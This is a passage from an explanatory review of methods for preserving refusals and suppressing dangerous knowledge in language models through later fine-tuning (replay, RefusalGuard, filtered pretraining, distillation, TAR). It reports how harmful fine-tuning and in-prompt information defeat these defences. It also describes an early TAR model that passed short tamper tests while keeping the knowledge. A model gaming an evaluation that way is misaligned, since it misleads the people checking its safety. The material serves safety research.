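*Unforgotten Safety* tests six methods from continual learning, the study of how networks learn one task after another. It considers a company that fine-tunes its own model on data that a customer uploads. The researchers first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film reviews or programming. The table gives attack success rates for ordinary training and four of the methods. In the last column, a tenth of the mathematics data consisted of harmful examples:

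| Method | What it does | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing to protect refusals | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for refusals | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | – |
| LwF | Keeps the last layer's activity on the customer's data close to the original | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that conflicts with stored refusals | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% |
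| DER | Replays stored refusals and the original token scores for them | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Replay with DER works well, but a few safety examples can repair a damaged model, so we can't tell whether replay preserves the old refusals or keeps reteaching them.

A-GEM is a cleaner test of interference because it never trains on the stored refusals, so it is unlikely to teach them again. Suppose the customer's data would change two weights by (2, −1), while the stored refusals would change them by (0, 1). The inner product is negative (−1), so the two changes conflict. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and changes the weights by (2, 0). Since A-GEM prevented nearly all the damage from harmless data, most of that damage probably came from updates that conflicted with refusals.

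This seems to contradict the result from Guo and colleagues, who chose the Alpaca examples with the least conflict but preserved few refusals. But their set of examples was fixed, whereas A-GEM checks for conflict at every step. Perhaps much of the conflict appears only after the weights have started to change, as the curved path described by Springer, Lee and colleagues would imply. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, so this is only a possible explanation.

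EWC did worst on mathematics and also cut programming accuracy from 20.7% to 8.5%. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that penalties on weight changes protected old facts less well than self-distillation. EWC may also underestimate how much some weights matter, because it relies on the Fisher matrix, which makes confident refusals look insensitive to weight changes.

Harmful data is a harder test, because it teaches the opposite reply to nearly the same keys. With 30% harmful examples, DER still held the attack success rate to 4.8%. LwF failed abruptly, going from 2.7% with 10% harmful examples to 55.6% with 20%. (The paper gives the same three rates for LwF on harmless data and on data with 10% harmful examples, which may be a copying error.)

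DER needs little safety data. With 50 stored safety examples, equal in number to 1% of the customer's data, the attack success rate was 3.5%, compared with 2.3% with 250 examples. But after training on the mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. It also solved slightly fewer mathematics problems.

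DER shows that one set of weights can hold both the refusals and the new task. But DER can't protect a model from someone who downloads the weights and trains without replay.

### Can a model write its own safety data?

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so another company can't replay it. In the 1990s, Robins got around a similar problem by recording a network's own outputs. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) also used models' own outputs, having each of four chat models write safety-related requests and then answer them. The researchers filtered the requests, used a second model to find unsafe replies and had those replies rewritten. The resulting examples made up 10% of the data in later training.

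Fang and colleagues tested the method on five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. It lowered the average share of harmful replies from 45.5% to 13.7% in Mistral, from 16.4% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5 and from 6.3% to 0.6% in Llama 3.

For Llama, however, little of this came from replaying what the model already did:

| Safety data mixed into Llama's training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
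| None | 6.28% |
| The model's own requests and replies, unchanged | 5.91% |
| Filtered requests, unsafe replies left out | 4.99% |
| Filtered requests, unsafe replies rewritten | 0.58% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewritten replies, which taught Llama to refuse requests it would originally have answered. On one set of harmful requests, Llama's rate of unsafe replies fell from 10.5% before any fine-tuning to less than 1% after mathematics training with the generated data.

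OLMo 2 offers a better test of preservation because its developers published its safety data. Replaying that data lowered the rate of harmful replies from 0.95% to 0.60%, and replaying the model's own unchanged examples lowered it to 0.55%. Replay therefore helped even without rewriting, though there was little damage to prevent.

More replay doesn't always preserve safety better. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of generated data from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of harmful replies after mathematics training rose from 0.86% to 8.07% on one test. They suggest that the extra data adds noise. Their theoretical bound on the loss of safety gets tighter as the share grows, so it doesn't explain the increase.

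### Protecting the refusal directions

If refusals depend on a few directions in a model's activity, protecting those directions might be enough. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, left a chat model's weights unchanged and trained small modules that edit its internal activity. They first found a cone of refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues had done, then penalised edits along them. The modules could still learn a new task by changing activity in other directions.

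In the main test of RefusalGuard, models were trained on only 10 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA training raised Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate to between 69% and 75% on three sets of requests, while RefusalGuard kept it at 2% or below. Accuracy on mathematics was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA. When the training data was harmless mathematics, the attack success rate was 34% to 39% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5% with RefusalGuard, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

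The safety results need some caution because two measures of them conflict. After RefusalGuard training, Llama refused at least 98% of the harmful requests by one measure, but 21% to 33% of its replies received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harm by another. A refusal should not score that high, so at least one of the measures must be unreliable.

In a separate set of runs on the same Llama model, training the modules without the penalty raised the attack success rate from 7% to 41%, while training them with it raised the rate to 12%. The protection therefore comes partly from the penalty, not just from using small modules.

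The run without the penalty also shows that a model can lose many refusals even though they haven't been erased. The model's original weights never changed, so removing the modules would bring the refusals back.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The methods above try to preserve refusals. Another approach is to make sure the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal if refusals fail. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and had no visible effect on unrelated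 abilities.

In tests on the biology questions in WMDP, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier defences, which a few hundred steps or fewer could usually undo.

They also trained the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they included a model that had learned the material in pretraining and then received circuit breaking, which trains small corrections that redirect the internal activity harmful text produces. Training on WikiText quickly undid the circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores.

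The filtered models serve as a control that most unlearning studies lack. They didn't learn the missing biology from WikiText, so the treated model's recovery must have come mostly from knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed but not erased.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool could use knowledge that isn't in its weights. Circuit breaking did reduce models' ability to answer from an abstract in the prompt.

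They also tried to fill the gap with documents containing deliberate errors, because the right answer might be harder to learn if a wrong one already occupies its key. Adding these documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

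Filtering alone can't teach a model to refuse. If a pair is left out of the matrix memory, its key retrieves only crosstalk from other pairs, which may produce a wrong answer, but there is no reason to expect a refusal. The model's tendency to answer questions comes from ordinary text and instructions, so removing documents about pathogens would leave it intact.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. They tested another team's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for harmful text in general, and found them no more consistently resistant to further training than unfiltered ones. The team that made those models and one other had already found that such filtering sometimes made safety training *easier* to get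 around, perhaps because a model needs to have seen harmful text to recognise it.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Filtering has to happen before pretraining. One alternative for a finished model is distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the existing one (the teacher). If suppression hides a skill from the teacher's outputs but leaves traces of it in the weights, the student should copy the behaviour without the traces.

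Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether models with different weights can behave identically. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new network with random weights to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. Both matched them almost perfectly.

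When the researchers then trained all of them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the new network, which learned at about the same speed as the model that had never seen Korean. The same happened with arithmetic, where the hidden skills were multiplication and division. As with the invented scores for adding, suppressing and erasing, trained networks can therefore give almost the same outputs while their weights store different information.

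In practice, a developer wouldn't have an English-only model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled that model into a new network. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean.

A student model can still learn whatever its teacher's outputs reveal. In the arithmetic test, the teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems after RMU, compared with 1.3% after another method, and distillation worked less well after RMU. RMU had also done more damage to the skills the model was meant to keep, so the teacher's remaining ability on the unwanted problems may not fully explain the difference.

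Training a new network costs almost as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, the researchers developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. It replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to remove and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. A higher α makes the removed skill harder to relearn but the rest more expensive to repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as resistant as full retraining on filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

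The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model that people use. UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by almost 5 points, and several other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general ability about as well. Lee, Foote and colleagues blame too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining.

The weaker damage may also have mattered. This test used α = 0.25 with no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. In a single matrix memory, this would shrink all the scores equally and leave the ranking of answers unchanged. In a deep network it disrupts the computation, but it could easily leave traces of the old skill.

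Distillation would probably work less well for refusals, which these experiments didn't test. A chat model that refuses to explain how a poison works may still discuss the same chemistry in a harmless conversation, and the student would learn it there. Many chat models also continue a harmful answer once it has begun, so a student that copied them closely would do the same.

### Training against later training

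Another approach is to accept that the knowledge is still there and try to make it harder to bring back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which first suppresses the unwanted knowledge. It then repeatedly simulates a short period of harmful fine-tuning, measures how much knowledge returns, and adjusts the original weights so that less would return next time.

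TAR was applied to Llama-3-8B, which was then put through up to 26 kinds of further training, mostly for 500 steps. On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After further training, the model treated with RMU averaged 64.9% and the TAR model 35.2%. TAR therefore blocked the recovery of most of the knowledge that came back after RMU. But it also lowered the score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of about 30% of the score above chance.

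An early version of TAR shows how a model can pass such a test without losing the knowledge. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the simulated fine-tuning, but the later steps succeeded, so a short test would have missed the problem. After Tamirisa and colleagues changed the training objective, the final version resisted the whole simulated attack, but its resistance varied when later training differed from the simulated attacks used to train it.

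TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After further training, the attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original chat model. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Independent tests weakened the early claims. O'Brien and colleagues report that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) both found that TAR models resisted fine-tuning poorly, wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes a similar criticism of defences for downloadable models more broadly.

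These failures suggest that TAR mostly strengthened the suppression. If it had erased the knowledge, the kind of fine-tuning should have made little difference, because any method would have had to teach the facts again.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Later training withstood | What success implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored refusals (DER) | Needs safety data; more needless refusals | Harmless data, and mixtures with up to 30% harmful examples | The same weights can hold the refusals and the new task |
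| Generated replay (GR-SAP) | Writing, checking and correcting the examples | Five harmless tasks | A model can supply useful safety data, but some of the gain is new learning |
| Protected directions (RefusalGuard) | Some accuracy on the new task | Harmless data, or 10 harmful examples | Changes along a few directions account for part of the loss |
| Filtered pretraining | Has to come before pretraining; may remove useful text | 10,000 steps on the missing subject | Missing knowledge has to be learned from new data |
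| Distillation after unlearning | Close to full retraining in its strongest form | 500 steps on the removed skill | Suppression leaves traces in the weights that the outputs need not reveal |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | About 11 points on general knowledge | Hundreds of steps in the original tests, less in independent ones | Training can strengthen suppression without erasing anything |

O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than either method alone. Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking makes the model worse at using that knowledge from the prompt. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and put the relevant information in the prompt, none of the defences held. Further training could undo the circuit breaking, and the prompt supplied the information that filtering had left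 out.
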